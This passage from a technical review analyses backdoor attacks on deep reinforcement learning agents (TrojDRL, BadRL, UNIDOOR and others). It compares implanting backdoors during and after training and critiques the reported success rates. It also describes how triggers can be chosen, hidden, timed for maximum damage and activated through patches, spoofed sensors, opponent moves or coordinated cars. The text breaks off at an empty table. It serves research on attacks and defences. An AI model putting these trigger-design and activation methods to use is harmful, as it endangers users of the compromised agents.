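The same comparison produced the low TrojDRL figures mentioned earlier, including an ASR of 26.90% in Breakout, where Kiourti and colleagues had reported 99% to 100% in 2019. The two studies share five games and roughly agree on Pong and Seaquest, but they disagree on Breakout, Q\*bert and Space Invaders, where the newer figures are all below 33%.

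The studies may have used different variants of the attack, which could explain the gap, but Vyas and colleagues do not say which variant they ran. TrojDRL's untargeted version makes the agent act at random, which would give an ASR of about 25% in Breakout. However, random play could not produce the results in Pong and Seaquest, which have more actions to choose from. Vyas and colleagues liken their own TrojanentRL, which had a similarly low ASR in Breakout, to the weak targeted attack. Using the weak attack would not explain the gap either, because the 2019 result covers both targeted variants, and the weak attack also reached an ASR close to 100% in Breakout when Rathbun and colleagues ran it.

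The studies also describe the attack success rate (ASR) differently. Kiourti and colleagues counted how often the agent took the target action in states that contained the trigger. Vyas and colleagues define the ASR as the share of target actions "taken during triggered episodes". If they included steps without the trigger, their ASR would be lower. But they used the same metric for both BadRL and InfrectroRL. In Breakout, BadRL had an ASR of 89.92% and InfrectroRL had an ASR of 99.86%.

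Judging by the scores, the backdoor itself seems to have been weaker. In 2019, the backdoored Breakout agents usually lost a life soon after the trigger appeared. In the newer test, the TrojDRL agent's score fell by only 53.13% when the trigger appeared. An agent that took the target action almost every time would be very unlikely to keep nearly half its score.

Shorter training might explain the weaker backdoor. Vyas and colleagues give no settings for TrojDRL. For TrojanentRL, they list 80 million training steps and a poisoning rate of 0.025% in Breakout, the same as in 2019. The agents that InfrectroRL edited had trained for 10 million steps. If TrojDRL also trained for 10 million steps at that poisoning rate, its training would have included 2,500 altered states instead of 20,000, but nothing in the paper indicates that it did.

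The cause is unknown, but the simplest guess is that TrojDRL's backdoor wasn't implanted properly when Vyas and colleagues reproduced the attack in these three games. InfrectroRL's large lead there is therefore weak evidence that editing weights produces a more reliable backdoor than poisoning training. By the 2019 figures, the two attacks are about equally reliable on Atari, and InfrectroRL's advantage is that it needs neither data nor a training run.

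## Is it easier to add a backdoor during training or afterwards?

A finished agent is usually easier to access, because anyone can download a published copy, but it is often harder to teach the backdoor. On simple tasks, a finished agent learns to respond to the trigger about as readily as an untrained one. On robot tasks, attacks that work well during training mostly fail on finished agents and also damage their ordinary behaviour. The best evidence comes from *Angel or Demon*, in which Ma and colleagues ran the same attacks in the scratch-training and republished-model scenarios.

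### The same four attacks in both scenarios

The four attacks are TrojDRL, BadRL, SleeperNets and UNIDOOR. Ma and colleagues tried them on nine tasks: four classic control problems (CartPole, Acrobot, MountainCar and Pendulum), two physics tasks (Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker) and three simulated robots (Hopper, Reacher and Half Cheetah). They designed 47 backdoor tasks, each of which pairs one or more triggers with target actions. They also trained the agents under eight settings, one ordinary and seven with a *plasticity intervention*, a change to the network or its training that helps an agent keep learning. With two scenarios and three random seeds, the number of cases is

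$$2\times 8\times 47\times 4\times 3=9{,}024$$

Five combinations of interventions add $2\times5\times47\times4\times3=5{,}640$ cases, for a total of 14,664.

The poisoning rate never exceeded 0.4%. All four attacks could also overwrite the recorded action, the edit UNIDOOR relies on for robots. This makes TrojDRL stronger here than its original weak version, which changed only states and rewards. BadRL is weaker than the original because the researchers removed its trigger optimisation. SleeperNets used the same constants on every task, although its success depends heavily on them. The study is therefore better for comparing the two scenarios than for ranking the attacks.

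### Success rates without any intervention

The table gives the average ASR when the agents have no plasticity intervention.

| Attack | Classic: scratch | Classic: republished | Physics: scratch | Physics: republished | Robots: scratch | Robots: republished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | 0.673 | 0.749 | 0.543 | 0.184 | 0.974 | 0.344 |
| BadRL | 0.613 | 0.698 | 0.435 | 0.277 | 0.025 | 0.005 |
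| SleeperNets | 0.705 | 0.724 | 0.620 | 0.149 | 0.493 | 0.099 |
| UNIDOOR | 0.801 | 0.772 | 0.834 | 0.326 | 0.888 | 0.264 |
| Average | 0.698 | 0.736 | 0.608 | 0.234 | 0.595 | 0.178 |

(The paper gives two values for SleeperNets on the physics tasks in each scenario. For the republished-model scenario they are 0.109 and 0.149, and only 0.149 fits the stated average. For scratch training they are 0.620 and 0.460, and the lower one would make the average 0.568.)

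On the classic tasks, agents were slightly easier to backdoor after training than during it. Those attacked after training had a BTP of 1.000, compared with 0.971 for those attacked during training. On the physics tasks, agents attacked after training also had a BTP of 1.000, but they mostly ignored the trigger. Their ASR was 0.234, slightly below the 0.25 that random play gives on Lunar Lander.

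On the robots, the attacker did worse on both measures in the republished-model scenario, where BTP averaged 0.745, compared with 0.867 in scratch training. The attacker starts with an agent that already does its task well, so the further training must have destroyed some of that skill. In an extreme case on Hopper, TrojDRL reached an ASR of 0.785 but left the robot unable to hop, with a BTP of 0.023.

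For TrojDRL and BadRL, those detailed results for the three robots average to a lower BTP than the summary gives. If the detailed results are right, the overall robot baseline is an ASR of about 0.16 and a BTP of about 0.59, which is even worse for the attacker.

In an earlier, smaller comparison, *UNIDOOR* (Ma et al., 2025) reported that when backdoors were added after training rather than during it, the ASR was 10.5 percentage points lower for single backdoors but 1.1 points higher for several backdoors in one agent. These differences are misleading because the results after training come from six tasks, while the results during training also include the robot and multi-agent tasks. On the same six tasks, the average ASR is lower after training in both cases, falling from 0.870 to 0.745 for single backdoors and from 0.840 to 0.688 for several. The comparison therefore doesn't support the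 paper's conclusion that the instability caused by several backdoors matters more than the finished agent's reduced ability to learn.

The fall for single backdoors again occurs mostly in the harder tasks. Bipedal Walker went from 0.891 to 0.333 and Lunar Lander from 0.913 to 0.711, while CartPole, MountainCar and Pendulum rose a little. The two papers agree, but they share authors and an attack, so the 2025 result does not independently confirm the earlier one.

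In *Angel or Demon*, Ma and colleagues also tested UNIDOOR with two other learning algorithms on two multi-agent tasks. With DDPG, where each agent learns separately, the ASR fell from 0.665 to 0.405 on one task and from 0.549 to 0.499 on the other. With MADDPG, where the agents share information during training, it fell from 0.654 to 0.000 and from 0.497 to 0.011. So the difficulty is not limited to PPO, the algorithm in the main experiments, though its size clearly depends on the algorithm.

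Ma and colleagues don't report how long the further training lasted, which affects all these comparisons. If it was much shorter than the original training, the finished agents were trained on fewer altered transitions at the same poisoning rate, and that would explain part of the difference. An attacker with the agent on his own machine could train it for longer.

### What plasticity interventions do

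Networks in reinforcement learning tend to lose *plasticity*, the ability to learn from new data, as training goes on. *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (Elsayed, Lan and colleagues, 2024) links many cases of this loss to growing weights, which become hard to change. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) also reports that weight growth and plasticity loss occur together. Researchers are still looking for the causes. *SingularClip* (2026) attributes some of the loss to weight matrices that come to stretch their inputs much more in some directions than in others.

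Ma and colleagues tested seven interventions:

- Shrink and perturb scales all weights down slightly after each update and adds a little of a freshly initialised network.
- Weight clipping cuts back every weight that leaves a fixed range.
- Spectral normalisation divides a weight matrix by its largest singular value, which limits how far a layer can stretch its input.
- Weight decay adds a small penalty for large weights to the training loss.
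- Layer normalisation rescales the signals within a layer to a common average and spread.
- ReDo periodically resets the neurons that are least active.
- Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) steps to nearby weights where the loss is higher, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. This favours solutions that still work when the weights change slightly.

In training without an attack, none of the seven changed BTP by more than 0.012, so a provider could use any of them on these tasks with little loss of performance.

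### Do the interventions help the attacker?

In the scratch-training scenario, Ma and colleagues found only modest effects. Layer normalisation produced the largest change in average ASR across the nine tasks, a relative fall of 8.84%, from about 0.64 to 0.59. ASR fell more on the robots, from 0.595 to 0.455, and rose slightly on the classic tasks. Layer normalisation also cut BTP by more than 30% on Acrobot and MountainCar, where rewards are rare.

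The small average may not carry over to other algorithms. In the multi-agent experiments, layer normalisation reduced the ASR during scratch training from 0.665 to 0.212 and from 0.549 to 0.185 with DDPG, and from 0.654 to 0.007 and from 0.497 to 0.104 with MADDPG. It had almost no effect on finished agents in the same tasks. Ma and colleagues say these results generally align with their main findings, but the pattern for layer normalisation is the reverse of the one they report for PPO.

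The next table shows the republished-model scenario, averaged over the four attacks.

| Setting | Classic: ASR | Physics: ASR | Robots: ASR | Classic: BTP | Physics: BTP | Robots: BTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.736 | 0.234 | 0.178 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.745 |
| Shrink and perturb | 0.726 | 0.195 | 0.108 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.516 |
| Weight clipping | 0.604 | 0.276 | 0.096 | 0.871 | 0.873 | 0.544 |
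| Spectral normalisation | 0.631 | 0.243 | 0.157 | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.565 |
| Weight decay | 0.720 | 0.251 | 0.163 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.611 |
| Layer normalisation | 0.729 | 0.178 | 0.125 | 0.912 | 1.000 | 0.568 |
| ReDo | 0.736 | 0.213 | 0.152 | 0.984 | 1.000 | 0.605 |
| SAM | 0.684 | 0.295 | 0.326 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.814 |

Weight clipping has the largest average effect, with relative falls of 17.46% in ASR and 20.19% in BTP. On the physics tasks, however, it raised TrojDRL's ASR from 0.184 to between 0.238 and 0.311 across the five clipping ranges that Ma and colleagues tried. BTP fell to between 0.832 and 0.909, which they take as evidence that clipping reliably weakens the attack. But the result is mixed for the defender, because the backdoor works more often even though it is easier to notice.

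(They also report that optimising BadRL's trigger makes it less sensitive to weight clipping. But the "weight clipping" figures for the version without optimisation match the main results for shrink and perturb, so the comparison probably contains a labelling error.)

They conclude that interventions matter more on finished agents than in scratch training. That holds clearly for BTP, since all six interventions other than SAM lowered it on the robots by 0.134 to 0.229. For ASR, it holds for weight clipping, spectral normalisation and SAM, but not for weight decay, layer normalisation and ReDo, where the average change is larger in scratch training in both absolute and relative terms.

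SAM is the only intervention that clearly helped the attacker. On the robots, it raised the ASR from 0.178 to 0.326 and the BTP from 0.745 to 0.814. Ma and colleagues report the ASR gain as 83.15%, which is the relative increase; the absolute increase is 0.148. On the classic tasks, SAM lowered the ASR slightly. In the multi-agent experiments, it raised the ASR of finished agents in all four comparisons, for example from 0.000 to 0.171 on one task with MADDPG.

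Combinations that included SAM raised ASR further on the robot tasks. SAM with spectral normalisation and weight clipping gave the highest average ASR, 0.418, with a BTP of 0.915. Nearly all of that gain came from TrojDRL, which rose from 0.344 to 0.916, and UNIDOOR, which rose from 0.264 to 0.620. SleeperNets fell slightly, from 0.099 to 0.089, and BadRL stayed below 0.05. On the physics tasks, the same combination gave an ASR of 0.237, which was close to the baseline and lower than with SAM alone. Combinations without SAM did not give the attacker a similar advantage.

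Ma and colleagues propose a score that a provider could use to predict which combinations of interventions are risky. It adds up how differently the interventions in a combination rank on three properties of the network. Three combinations with SAM scored 9.43, 17.42 and 18.64, and their attack success rates on the robots were 0.368, 0.417 and 0.418. The rates rise with the scores, but the last two rates are nearly equal, and three points from one group of tasks are too few to rely on the score for predicting risk.

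A provider can't rely on these interventions for protection. The attacker runs the further training himself and can switch off weight clipping, the intervention with the largest average effect, without harming the agent. Layer normalisation and spectral normalisation are harder to remove, because the finished network depends on them, but they lowered the ASR on the robots only to 0.125 and 0.157. The attacker may also add interventions the provider never used. In their summary for a general audience, Ma and colleagues call the protection from most of these interventions "a slight shield", which seems about right.

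### Why would a finished agent resist?

Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to competition for weights. In scratch training, the network starts with random weights and learns its ordinary task and the backdoor together, so the two behaviours adapt to each other as they form. In a finished agent, the attacker has to change weights that the ordinary task already uses, and the training keeps repairing the ordinary behaviour while it builds the new one. They use the term *pathways* for groups of connected weights that together produce a behaviour.

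Several measurements fit this account. Finished agents have much larger weights than agents in scratch training, and a backdoor enlarges a small number of weights in the second layer. Elsayed and colleagues argue that large weights are hard to change. Because the backdoor enlarges so few weights, clipping or resetting them could break it, which would explain why it is fragile. Ordinary behaviour depends on many weights together, which would explain why BTP falls more than ASR when an intervention disturbs the network.

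Ma and colleagues also compared how different states pull on the weights. For each pair among 64 states, they calculated the cosine of the angle between the two loss gradients:

$$\frac{\langle g_i,g_j\rangle}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_j\rVert}$$

A value of 1 means both states push the weights in the same direction, and 0 means they push at right angles. In the case they show, the values between the state with the trigger and the ordinary states were near 0 without spectral normalisation and close to 1 with it. They interpret this to mean that spectral normalisation makes the backdoor share the weights of the ordinary task, and that shared weights are harder to keep stable.

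This measurement fits the account less well than they suggest. If two gradients are at right angles, a small step that teaches the backdoor leaves the loss on ordinary states nearly unchanged. Without an intervention, then, the two tasks should interfere very little over small steps, which makes it less clear why a finished agent would resist the backdoor. Larger steps could still cause conflict, but the cosine doesn't measure that.

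The pathways are an interpretation, since nobody in the study located one, removed it and showed that the backdoor disappeared while the ordinary behaviour survived. The study also says that clipping affects finished agents strongly because many of their weights exceed the limit. That can be true only if the provider did not clip the weights during the original training, and an agent trained with clipping throughout might respond quite differently.

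For SAM there is a theorem. Let $u_b$ be the direction in which the altered transitions push the weights, $g$ the average gradient of a batch of training data, and $r$ the part of $g$ that comes from ordinary transitions. Ordinary training changes the weights in proportion to $g$. SAM adds a term that depends on the curvature of the loss, and the effect of one more altered transition along $u_b$ is then larger by a factor of

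$$1+\frac{\rho\,\lambda_b\,\lVert r\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^3}$$

where $\rho$ is the size of SAM's exploratory step and $\lambda_b$ the curvature in the direction $u_b$. With $\rho=0.05$, $\lambda_b=20$, $\lVert g\rVert=1$ and $\lVert r\rVert^2=0.75$ (made-up values), the factor is 1.75.

The proof assumes that all altered transitions push in exactly the same direction, that ordinary transitions still contribute to the batch, and that the loss curves upwards along $u_b$ independently of the ordinary task. It covers a single update and doesn't show that the whole attack succeeds. It also treats the two scenarios alike, but in the experiments SAM raised the ASR on the robots from 0.178 to 0.326 on finished agents and only from 0.595 to 0.602 in scratch training, so the theorem can't fully explain the difference. Ma and colleagues explain it with the competition account, in which SAM helps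 most where the backdoor has trouble forming.

Lost plasticity, which Ma and colleagues proposed in 2025, would be a simpler explanation. They suggested that agents with more plasticity would be more vulnerable and that an attacker might benefit from restoring it. The later results mostly go against this prediction, as six of the seven interventions designed to preserve plasticity lowered the average ASR on finished agents. The explanation could still hold if these methods prevent the loss better than they cure it, or if they don't preserve the right kind of plasticity. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers on-policy algorithms such as PPO, reports that layer normalisation cured the loss on training data but had inconsistent effects on new data.

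A finished agent also explores less because it has settled on actions that work, so it rarely tries the target action by itself. Overwriting recorded actions should reduce this problem but may not remove it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* warns that plasticity, exploration and performance are hard to separate. Its method could serve as a test, because it gives the network fresh capacity to learn without changing its current predictions or the number of trainable weights. If finished agents learned the backdoor easily after this change, lost plasticity would be the likely reason it was hard to add before. *Plasticine* (2025) provides common tools for measuring plasticity loss and comparing remedies, so the experiment should be practical.

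The small size of the networks is another reason for caution. The policies in the main experiments have three or four layers of 64 units. If competition for weights is the problem, a network with more spare capacity might take in a backdoor more easily after training. The results on CartPole and the other classic tasks weakly support this, since the finished agents showed no resistance there and the tasks probably need only part of even a small network. But these tasks are also easier in other ways, and the study didn't vary network size.

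### Is it cheaper to attack a finished agent?

Ma and colleagues say that adding a backdoor to a finished agent is "often more convenient and cost-effective than training from scratch", but they give no cost figures. The claim is plausible if the attacker would otherwise have to train a whole agent himself. In their own scratch-training scenario, though, the provider pays for the training and the attacker only interferes with it, so the attacker's computing bill may be close to zero. In the republished-model scenario, he pays for all the further training.

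Citing earlier work, Dai and colleagues describe attacks on finished models as fast and requiring few resources, and their own attack needed only ten recorded episodes. The main advantage is access, since downloading a model file is much easier than interfering unnoticed with a private training run. The attacker can also measure the agent's score before starting and try to preserve it, whereas an attacker in the middle of a training run would have to estimate what score to preserve.

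Working in private also lets him try again. An intruder in a training run may get one chance, but someone with his own copy can restart from the clean file, test each result and publish only the best. Average success rates understate what he can achieve if results vary from one attempt to the next. In the 2025 experiments, the average of 0.333 for single backdoors on Bipedal Walker came with a BTP of 1.000 and a harmonic mean of 0.333, which is the pattern one would expect if a third of the cases succeeded completely and the rest failed. If each attempt had an independent one-in-three chance, five attempts would produce at least one success with a probability of

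$$1-\left(\tfrac23\right)^5\approx0.87$$

The successes might depend on the trigger and target action rather than on luck, in which case the attacker would have to vary those. Repeating the attack would help little on Half Cheetah, where UNIDOOR's attack success rate on agents that were already trained was 0.004, with a standard deviation of 0.002.

The low success rates on robots also come from only one technique, further training by trial and error on altered transitions. An attacker who edits the weights directly, as Vyas and colleagues did on Atari games, doesn't have to make the agent learn anything. TrojanTO had much higher success rates on robots, but it attacks a different kind of model, so its rates aren't directly comparable with the 0.178 for agents that learn by trial and error. Even so, *Angel or Demon* doesn't show that finished robot policies are safe.

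An attacker who adds the backdoor after training needs less access but has more trouble distributing the agent. A backdoor injected during training reaches everyone who uses the provider's official release, while an altered copy reaches only the people who choose it over the original. Vyas and colleagues describe an attacker who uploads the copy under a deceptively similar name, which is easy to do. The attack then depends on users not checking who published the file, and on the agent still performing well enough to pass for the original. The altered robots in *Angel or Demon* had an average BTP of 0.745, so many of them would have trouble passing for the original.

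## How is the backdoor activated after deployment?

After deployment, the attacker can usually no longer change the agent's weights or rewards. He can only make the trigger appear in what the agent observes. *BadRL*, by Cui, Han and colleagues, lets the attacker change the state the agent perceives, but the next state and the reward still depend on the true state and the agent's action. If he makes a lander's tilt sensor report that the craft is upside down, the craft stays upright, and all the harm comes from the agent's response.

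How hard it is to activate the backdoor depends on how the trigger reaches the agent. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) distinguishes backdoors that respond to altered observations from those that respond to another agent's actions. The difficulty also depends on whether the attacker has to tamper with data on its way to the network or can simply move something in the agent's surroundings.

### Patches and false sensor readings

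TrojDRL's trigger overwrites part of the screen. With $\lambda$ for a mask and $\Delta$ for the pattern, the altered state is

$$\tilde s=(1-\lambda)\cdot s+\lambda\cdot\Delta$$

The mask is 1 in a small square at the top left of the latest frame and 0 everywhere else, so the patch changes only that square. Anyone who can intercept the frame before it reaches the network can add the patch.

Activating a backdoor is much harder on a road. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* that an attacker normally can't write into a car's camera data. The attacker would have to print the trigger patch or put an object by the road, and a pattern that works from one angle, distance or light may fail in another.

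False sensor readings raise a similar problem. In the Lunar Lander experiments, the attacker overwrites one of the eight numbers the agent observes, but on a real craft he would have to tamper with the sensor or its connection to the controller.

### Ordinary objects as triggers

The attacker doesn't need to modify the agent's observations if the trigger can occur in the environment anyway. *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (Ashcraft and Karra, 2021) defines an *in-distribution trigger* as a pattern in observations that the environment can produce. A *simple trigger*, such as a patch in the corner of the screen, creates observations that the environment can't produce on its own.

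Ashcraft and Karra tested the idea in a grid game where the agent has to cross a river of lava through a gap and reach a green square. The trigger is a line of three extra lava squares that forms a T or a cross with the river. The agent reached the green square in 97 of 100 episodes without the trigger, and it walked into the lava pattern in 94 of 100 episodes in which it had seen the trigger. They hypothesize that such triggers are harder to detect because detectors typically look for anomalies.

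An in-distribution trigger can appear without the attacker's help. In Pursuit, a game in which several agents must surround a moving target, Ashcraft and Karra retrained one clean agent to get within one step of surrounding the target and then not finish. This near-success is the trigger, and it occurs in every successful hunt, so an ordinary test of the agent would probably reveal the behaviour.

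In *PNAct*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the arrangement of objects as the trigger for a backdoor in agents trained under safety constraints. Such an agent receives a *cost* as well as a reward, for instance when it enters a hazard. It has to maximise its return while keeping the expected total cost below a limit, here 25. The simulated arena contains a goal, eight hazards and five vases that normally stand in random places. The trigger is one vase in the centre of the arena and one on each of its four sides.

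During injection, the agent learns to copy a reckless policy when the vases are in the trigger arrangement and a safe policy otherwise. With the trigger present, it takes more risks on the way to the goal, and its reward usually rises, so a user who monitored only the reward would see nothing wrong. In one setting, the trigger increased the average cost from 22.9 to 55.2 and the average reward from 21.0 to 24.3.

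Guo and colleagues tried 45 combinations of robot, safe training method and trigger frequency. In 40 of them, the agent exceeded the cost limit only when the trigger was present, without losing reward. All five failures occurred when the trigger appeared in training only once every 20 or 25 episodes. A few of the successes were too close to the limit to be conclusive. Two ant-like robots exceeded it with average costs of 25.25 and 25.51, but the costs of individual episodes varied by about 25 to 30 around those averages.

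### Another agent's moves

An attacker can activate a backdoor through their own moves in a game or their driving in traffic. *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) showed this in four contests between simulated humanoid or four-legged robots. When the attacker's robot stands still for a few steps, the victim starts playing to lose.

The victim has to keep playing badly after the opponent starts moving again, so Wang and colleagues gave it an LSTM. The LSTM's memory fades within hundreds of steps, so they also trained the losing behaviour to be fast by penalising every step the game lasted. It lost in 12% to 51% fewer steps than an agent that did nothing.

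| Game | Victim wins: no trigger | Victim wins: trigger | Victim loses: no trigger | Victim loses: trigger | Ties: trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (four-legged) | 49.9% | 23.8% | 45.0% | 73.8% | 2.4% |
| Run to Goal (humanoid) | 47.1% | 9.9% | 52.2% | 20.8% | 69.3% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.9% | 17.0% | 50.1% | 83.0% | 0.0% |
| Sumo | 28.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 34.4% | 54.7% |

The trigger makes the victim lose more often in only three of the four games, although Wang and colleagues state the result without this exception. In the fourth, the humanoid version of Run to Goal, most triggered games end in a tie and the opponent's share of wins falls from 52.2% to 20.8%, so an attacker who wanted to win would do better without the trigger.

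A longer trigger generally works better but is easier to notice. In You Shall Not Pass, the victim won 27.8% of games after the opponent stood still for 5 steps, but none after 30.

Other researchers have used vehicles as triggers. *Stop-and-Go* (2020), by Wang and colleagues, describes an attacker who speeds up or slows down one car to activate a backdoor in a system that controls traffic congestion. The triggering vehicle doesn't need any sensible connection to the response. *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* (2023), which studies networks that predict where road users will go, notes that even a vehicle behind the target can serve as the trigger.

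In 2025, Chen and colleagues coordinated several cars to activate the backdoor. In their example, when two cars overtake the victim at the same time, one on each side, the victim suddenly turns left. The attacker's cars must avoid collisions and obviously aggressive driving.

They describe each manoeuvre in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about what happens when. For a joint overtaking manoeuvre, the condition is

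$$\Phi=\bigwedge_i \mathbf F_{[t_i^s,\,t_i^e]}\ \mu_i$$

where $\mu_i$ means that car $i$ is inside a given region, and $\mathbf F$ means that this happens at some moment between $t_i^s$ and $t_i^e$. The condition holds only if every car reaches its region within its time window. A program simulates the cars and scores how well they meet the condition. If they don't, it randomly changes their starting positions and speeds and tries again.

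Chen and colleagues tested six combinations of manoeuvre and target action on five driving agents trained offline. The agents drove in MetaDrive, a simulator that gave them their heading, speed and lidar-based information as a list of numbers instead of raw sensor data. The tests therefore don't show whether a real car's perception system would reliably detect the manoeuvre, or whether human drivers could perform it accurately enough.

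All the trigger demonstrations so far in this section took place in games or simulators. Daze's two physical robots responded to a trigger in view of their cameras, but only in a handful of demonstrations.

### When is one wrong action enough?

A car that turns sharply at a junction may crash before it can correct the mistake. In Breakout, moving the paddle right while the ball is still far away does almost no harm, because the agent can move it back.

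Kiourti and colleagues measure *time to failure*, the number of consecutive states that must carry the trigger before the agent loses a life. The backdoored Breakout agents averaged about 25 states. An attacker who could show the trigger patch only once would have to choose the moment well.

Cui and colleagues work out which moments do the most damage. They define the *attack value* of a state as

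$$V_A(s)=Q^*(s,\pi^*(s))-Q^*(s,a^\dagger)$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ and then plays as well as possible. Suppose the target action is moving right. With the ball far away, both the best action and moving right might be worth 20, so the attack value is 0. With the ball about to pass on the left, the best action might still be worth 20 and moving right only 5, which gives an attack value of 15. The attacker inserts the trigger only in states whose attack value is high compared with those he has seen before.

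| Game | BadRL: states with trigger | BadRL: fall in score | BadRL: ASR | TrojDRL: states with trigger | TrojDRL: fall in score | TrojDRL: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 4.69% | 100% | 100% | 12.47% | 87.75% | 99.40% |
| Breakout | 0.47% | 84.90% | 100% | 1.04% | 3.13% | 26.78% |
| Q\*bert | 0.99% | 75.88% | 100% | 2.02% | 5.35% | 35.29% |
| Space Invaders | 4.90% | 76.13% | 100% | 8.62% | 32.63% | 15.93% |

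Only the Pong result provides much evidence about timing. Both backdoors worked in that game, and BadRL did more damage than TrojDRL with less than half as many triggers. In the other three games, the TrojDRL agents took the target action in only 16% to 35% of the states with the trigger, so they had hardly learned the backdoor, and better timing would not have helped much. The reason may be that the poisoning rates, 0.002% to 0.003%, were about a tenth of the rate Kiourti and colleagues used.

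This precision requires the attacker to estimate $Q^*$ beforehand in a simulator, watch the deployed agent as it acts, and alter its observation at the right step. A patch that stays on the screen requires none of these steps.

An attacker can also show the trigger for one unbroken run of steps. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), a study of backdoored agents in mobile networks, does this for its version of SleeperNets. For TrojDRL it shows the trigger at every step of a triggered episode, and for BadRL only at the most sensitive steps. These schedules are for injection, but the attacker would presumably do best to use the same schedule after deployment, as the TrojanTO results suggest.

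### Agents that stay switched

A network with memory can go on following the attacker's policy after the trigger has disappeared, as the grid-walking agent of Yang and colleagues did after a single appearance. An LSTM stores information in *cells*, and at each step it updates them by

$$c_t=f_t\odot c_{t-1}+i_t\odot \tilde c_t$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, $\tilde c_t$ is the new information, and the gates $f_t$ and $i_t$, both between 0 and 1, control how much of the old content to keep and how much of the new to add. If a cell's gate $f_t$ stays at 0.999, a value written when the trigger appeared keeps about 90% of its strength after a hundred steps, compared with less than 1% if the gate stays at 0.95.

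Yang and colleagues found a few cells in the backdoored agent that changed when the trigger appeared and did not return to normal. They found no such cells in the clean agent. When they changed such cells by hand, the agent headed for the other destination but still avoided the holes, so the cells seem to store the agent's choice of goal rather than its ability to walk.

An agent can take time to switch to the attacker's behavior after seeing the trigger. With the trigger, the agent reached the attacker's destination in 99.4% of trials on a 19-by-19 grid with 19 holes, but in only 54.9% on a 7-by-7 grid with 7 holes. Yang and colleagues suggest that the network's memory cells don't have time to settle on the small grid. They also suggest that an attacker might delay the switch deliberately, so that the agent sees the trigger, behaves normally, and changes course only at a critical decision.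 An investigator would then have trouble connecting the change to the trigger.

*A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a backdoor whose trigger is a pattern over several observations, so no single observation contains all of it. The attacker also controls how long the hidden behaviour lasts.

An attacker can also steer an agent without memory if it contains several backdoors. In UNIDOOR, Ma and colleagues assign each trigger its own target action, so the attacker could show the triggers in sequence and have the lander fire first one engine and then another. But each added action lowers the chance that the whole sequence succeeds. UNIDOOR reached an average ASR of 0.677 for agents with several backdoors, so a sequence of three actions would succeed with a probability of only $0.677^3\approx0.31$ if the responses were independent. The attacker could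 repeat a trigger that failed if the situation had not changed in the meantime.

### Fitting the trigger to the network

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TooBadRL*, choose the sensor reading and its false value systematically. They first let the agent train normally until its performance levels off. Then they calculate *Shapley values*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who contributed to it. Here the contributors are the sensor readings, and $\phi_j(s)$ is the credit that reading $j$ gets for the policy's output in state $s$. The attacker ranks the readings by their average absolute credit over $N$ states,

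$$I_j=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|\phi_j(s^{(i)})\big|$$

and puts the trigger in the highest-ranked reading, or in several of them. A gradient search then finds the value $v$, within the sensor's valid range, that makes the target action most probable.

Across nine control and robot tasks with agents trained by PPO, TooBadRL's ASR averages 0.940, compared with 0.840 for UNIDOOR in the same tests. Ordinary performance is nearly equal, at 0.904 and 0.909. On the study's combined score, TooBadRL comes first in five of the nine tasks. The learning algorithm makes a large difference, since the average ASR is only 0.626 with A2C, another actor-critic method. (For PPO, the introduction quotes higher success rates than the main results do. For Pendulum, it gives 0.971 instead of 0.899.)

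The ranking does not account for whether an attacker could falsify the chosen sensor's readings. A reading that strongly influences the policy is useless to the attacker if it comes from a sealed unit inside the robot.

*Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (ICML 2026) takes the opposite approach. Its attack, SpecDRL, hides the trigger in the parts of the observation to which the agent is least sensitive, and the paper reports a success rate near 100% in 12 Atari environments. Both approaches can work because injection can strengthen a response the network already has or teach it a new one. A faint pattern spread over a screen is hard to see, but the attacker probably has to write it directly into the observation, since a camera would blur or lose it.

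### Accidental activation

A backdoor can also activate without the trigger. On a 23-by-23 grid without holes, Yang and colleagues' agent walked to the attacker's destination in all 1,000 trials, though these amount to one failure repeated, since a grid without holes is the same every time. Between the 23rd and 30th steps, the memory cells that held the agent's goal drifted out of their normal range. In other cases, a triggered agent lost the attacker's goal on the way. Most of these failures occurred on grids quite unlike those used in training.

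Chen and colleagues found that a driving agent trained to react when two cars overtook it together also reacted when only one did, because the two situations look very similar to the agent. They corrected this with *negative training*, which adds near misses to the training data, paired with the correct response. Yang and colleagues had suggested a related remedy in 2019, a large penalty whenever the hidden policy starts without the trigger. They expected that making the agent harder to set off by accident would also make it miss some real triggers.

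In-distribution triggers can by design appear during normal operation, as can some sensor triggers, so they may activate the backdoor by accident. One Lunar Lander trigger sets the left leg's sensor to 0, but the sensor also reads 0 throughout an ordinary descent. Until that leg touches the ground, the agent can't distinguish a triggered reading from a normal one.

An accident may be the only sign of a backdoor that a user sees. Testing the agent in unfamiliar settings is more likely to produce such an accident than repeatedly testing it in the setting it was trained for.

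### Does an attacker who controls the observations need a backdoor?

Someone who can alter what an agent observes could attack a clean agent with an adversarial example, and Kiourti and colleagues note that this can work even without access to the network's weights. If the attacker can rewrite every observation, a backdoor is largely unnecessary. For example, the attacker could make a lander with a clean policy crash by showing it a false descent.

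A backdoor makes the second stage of the attack easier. Guo and colleagues point out that adversarial examples require a specific method for designing the change, often a search along the network's gradients, and that simple patterns have little effect. A coloured block is enough to activate a backdoor. The table also includes adversarial policies, in which the attacker trains an opponent to beat a fixed victim.

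| | Adversarial example | Adversarial policy | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
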